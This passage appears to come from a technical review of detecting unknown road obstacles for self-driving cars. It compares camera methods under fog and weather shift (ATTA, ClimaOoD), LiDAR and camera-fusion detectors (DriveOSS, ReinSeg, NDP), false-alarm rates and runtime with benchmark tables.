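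The first stage changes the network's batch normalization. These layers rescale features using means and variances recorded during training, which no longer fit if fog changes the features. ATTA compares the image's own statistics with the recorded ones and estimates the probability $P$ that the image comes from a new domain. It then mixes the two means:

$$\hat\mu=P\,\mu(x)+(1-P)\,\mu_{\text{train}}.$$

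It mixes the variances in the same way. If a feature averages 2 in training and 5 in a foggy image, and $P$ is 0.9, the new mean is 4.7, so the layer removes most of the shift caused by the fog. If $P$ is close to zero, the network barely changes.

The second stage makes the network more confident without hiding the anomalies. Ordinary test-time adaptation often lowers the entropy of every prediction, which can make the network confident that a cow is a car. ATTA adds an outlier class to avoid this. It fits two Gaussian distributions to the image's anomaly scores to convert each score into an outlier probability. Pixels below 0.3 count as known, those above 0.6 count as outliers, and ATTA ignores the rest. A single training step on the last part of the network then separates the known pixels more clearly from the outliers. ATTA resets the network to its original state before the next image.

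| Test | PEBAL AP | AP with ATTA | PEBAL FPR95 | FPR95 with ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.1 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static, altered | 57.0 | 87.1 | 97.2 | 2.9 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 58.8 | 65.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| RoadAnomaly | 45.1 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 33.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 40.8 | 31.6 |
| Obstacle track | 5.0 | 76.5 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

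Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the altered images, so its result on them is somewhat inflated. The rise from 5.0 to 76.5 on the obstacle track is the best evidence that domain shift caused PEBAL's failure there. On RoadAnomaly, the first stage, which corrects the normalization, raised AP to 55.8 on its own, while the second stage alone raised it to 48.1, so the first stage brings most of the gain.

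Deciding when to adapt also matters. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the streets resemble those in Cityscapes, always using the new image's statistics lowered PEBAL's AP from 58.8 to 35.0.

ATTA helps weaker detectors less. On RoadAnomaly, it raised MaxLogit's AP only from 19.0 to 24.0 with the same network. On the obstacle track, it still scores below maximised entropy, which uses no adaptation. Transformers such as Swin and DINOv2 mostly use a kind of normalization that stores no training statistics, so ATTA's first stage has little to correct in them. ATTA also fits two groups of scores to every image, even one with no unknown objects, so it might treat the most unusual part of a normal scene as an outlier.

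### Training on more kinds of weather

A network could also learn about bad weather before it is used. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao and colleagues add the outline of an unknown object to a street's label map and have an image generator draw the whole scene again, with a text prompt that sets the place, time and weather. The new image therefore contains both a domain shift and an unknown object. Training then compares the anomaly scores of three kinds of pixel:

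$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\sum\max(0,\lambda_1-(u_o-u_i))+\sum\max(0,\lambda_2-(u_o-u_c))\\&+\sum\max(0,\lambda_3+(u_c-u_i)).\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_o$ is the score of an unknown object, $u_i$ that of a known class in the original image, and $u_c$ that of a known class in the generated one. The margins $\lambda$ set the desired gaps between these scores. The first two terms raise the scores of unknown objects above those of known classes in both images, and the last stops snow from raising the score of a road.

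Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, use generated scenes for both training and testing. Their generator produces street scenes in six kinds of weather and lighting, including rain, fog, snow and night. Another program places objects on the drivable area and makes distant ones smaller. The team selected 1,200 of the 10,230 training images for testing.

The weather test used four detectors as originally published, so the shared images gave them no advantage. The results group all difficult conditions as "adverse", and the table averages them over six settings, such as motorways and tunnels.

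| Method | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 78.9 | 77.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| RbA | 49.8 | 48.1 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.8 | 58.5 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| UNO | 79.8 | 78.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

All four get slightly worse in adverse weather. The paper's text gives a larger rise in average FPR95, from 7.8% to 11.0%, but its table gives a rise from about 14.5% to 15.4%. Results vary more with the setting than with the weather. In clear conditions, RPL's AP is 87.2 in car parks and 69.5 in tunnels, although some of that gap may come from differences in the objects.

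These small losses are weak evidence that the detectors would work in real storms. The clear images are also synthetic, so the comparison measures only the extra effect of generated weather. The artificial fog in the ATTA experiment reduced PEBAL's performance far more, possibly because the fog was heavier, the network was older, or both.

Training on ClimaOoD raised AP in 14 of 16 comparisons on four other datasets, by 2.9 points on average over all 16. To test whether variety matters, Liu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. On RoadAnomaly21, RbA's AP was 89.4 with its usual kinds of synthetic data, 90.2 with clear city streets from ClimaOoD and 91.3 with ClimaOoD's full range of weather and settings. On the obstacle images, AP fell slightly, from 98.4 to 98.3 and then 98.0. Varied scenes seem to help a little, but the test datasets contain little bad weather, so the benefit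 in snow or fog is unknown. The starting scores also differ from published ones. For example, UNO's AP on the obstacle images is 80.1 in this study and 93.2 in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues.

### What a laser scanner can and cannot see

LiDAR avoids some of these problems because it measures shape with its own light. Its measurements are much the same on a dark road as on a sunlit one, and a stain on the asphalt shows up as flat. It also measures the distance to an object, which a single camera can only estimate.

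LiDAR's main weakness is that it takes few measurements. The scanner in DriveOSS, the October 2026 benchmark of LiDAR and camera data, has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees from top to bottom. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 31 cm apart at 50 metres and 62 cm apart at 100 metres. A 30 cm box gets about one row of points at 50 metres. At 100 metres the beams may miss it completely, although it is still almost 7 pixels high in a Cityscapes image. LiDAR also records no colour, and an object lying flat on the road has little shape to detect.

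*3DLabelProp* (2025), a study of how LiDAR segmentation generalises, notes that a change of sensor is a far more important source of domain shift for LiDAR than for cameras. A LiDAR detector may therefore need retraining when a manufacturer changes the scanner.

### LiDAR and cameras together

*DriveOSS* pairs 12,661 LiDAR frames with 75,966 images from six cameras. They cover 52 real scenes by day and night, including rain and snow. The unknown objects include ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. The training scenes contain none of the unknown objects and come from different routes.

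The next table shows some of the test results. LIDO compares each point's features with those of the known classes. Mask4Former3D and LCPS are segmentation networks, and each has a version that also uses a camera.

| Detector | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | LiDAR | 4.4 | 32.7 |
| Mask4Former3D with RbA | LiDAR | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| Mask4Former3D with MaxLogit | LiDAR | 10.4 | 97.6 |
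| Mask4Former3D with MaxLogit | LiDAR and camera | 5.9 | 98.5 |
| LCPS with MaxLogit | LiDAR | 0.4 | 83.1 |
| LCPS with MaxLogit | LiDAR and camera | 1.5 | 77.0 |

None of these detectors is good enough to use in a car. Adding a camera helps one network and harms the other. It also raised Mask4Former3D's mIoU on known classes from 35.0% to 48.4% in the validation scenes, which contain no unknown objects, but lowered it from 31.1% to 28.5% in the test scenes, apparently because the camera features transfer less well to new surroundings.

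DriveOSS could show how much weather matters, but its anomaly results combine all conditions. Clear scenes contain 77% of the anomalous test points, and rain, snow and night have only two test sequences each. The benchmark also doesn't score noisy laser returns, so false alarms on falling snow presumably don't count.

Recent methods do better on STU, an older LiDAR dataset recorded in clear daylight. *ReinSeg*, from November 2026, adds images from eight cameras to LIDO. It divides the ground into squares of 25 cm, and each square that contains laser points searches all eight images for relevant features. These features may change a LiDAR point's feature vector $f$ by at most a tenth of its length:

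$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert\leq 0.1\,\lVert f\rVert.$$

On the STU validation scans, AP rose from 27.5 to 35.7 and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. Removing the limit cut AP to 18.4, below the original 27.5. But the LiDAR part, which the team first retrained together with the image part, already had an FPR95 of 12.9% when tested without images, and adding the new layers, still without images, raised AP to 33.0.

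When ReinSeg received pictures from another place on the same drive, its AP fell only to 35.0, so the images available at test time contribute less than the headline result suggests. Relying less on the images is also an advantage, because AP stayed at least 6 points above LIDO's even with all the cameras blacked out.

The ReinSeg paper has no comparison with NDP, a stronger method that uses LiDAR alone. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present NDP in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They create artificial obstacles by raising patches of road into smooth, random shapes, and train a module to correct the anomaly scores for the large differences in how common the classes are. NDP has an AP of 74.2 and an FPR95 of 1.4% on the validation scans, and an AP of 61.3 on the hidden test scans.

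Training only on raised patches gave an AP of 67.1, compared with 2.1 for training only on unlabelled background objects. Despite its high AP, NDP found just 26% of the unknown objects in the hidden test. Li and colleagues did not test NDP in rain or snow, and DriveOSS does not include it. LIDO's AP is 27.5 on STU and 4.4 on DriveOSS, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

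### Thresholds, false alarms and speed on the road

DriveOSS reports a rare test of a detector that keeps a threshold chosen on other scenes. With LIDO's threshold set for 95% recall on the validation data, the IoU for unknown objects in the test scenes was only 1.07%. The mIoU for known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because LIDO marked so many ordinary points as unknown.

None of the ATTA, ClimaOoD, DriveOSS, ReinSeg and NDP papers, nor the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, reports the number of false alarms per kilometre. ReinSeg comes closest by counting points, and at 95% recall it flags about 10,500 normal points per scan, against about 45 anomalous ones. NDP's FPR95 would correspond to about 1,400 normal points per scan. These counts don't give the number of false alarms, because a thousand points could belong to a single patch of road.

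The missing figure matters because even one needless braking per kilometre would be unacceptable. On the obstacle track, maximised entropy produced 151 false components in 327 images at the most lenient overlap threshold. A camera that takes 10 images per second takes 720 per kilometre at 50 km/h, so the same rate on the road would mean roughly 330 false components per kilometre. The true number of separate alarms would probably be lower, because one stain appears in many frames and the test roads are unusually varied.

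The benchmarks also provide the correct road area, which a car has to detect. Shoeb and colleagues note that a separate network often does this in practice. Snow could cause errors in that network too, and obstacles on any part of the road it missed would go unchecked.

Published speeds come from desktop graphics cards:

| Method | Graphics card | Time per image or scan | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
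| DeepLabv3+ without ATTA | TITAN Xp | 1.2 s | 17 m |
| DeepLabv3+ with ATTA | TITAN Xp | 2.7 s | 38 m |
| LCPS with camera | RTX 4090 | 0.18 s | 2.5 m |
| LIDO, in DriveOSS | RTX 4090 | 0.068 s | 0.9 m |
| ReinSeg | RTX 4090 | 0.046 s | 0.6 m |

ATTA takes only 1.5 seconds if it skips the check for domain shift, which might be safe while the weather stays the same. ReinSeg can process about 20 scans per second, but its paper calls the method deployable without testing it on a vehicle's computer. The other four papers don't report speeds on such hardware either. Shoeb and colleagues consider the Swin-L encoder, with about 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use in cars. They recommend compressing detectors or training smaller networks to imitate them.
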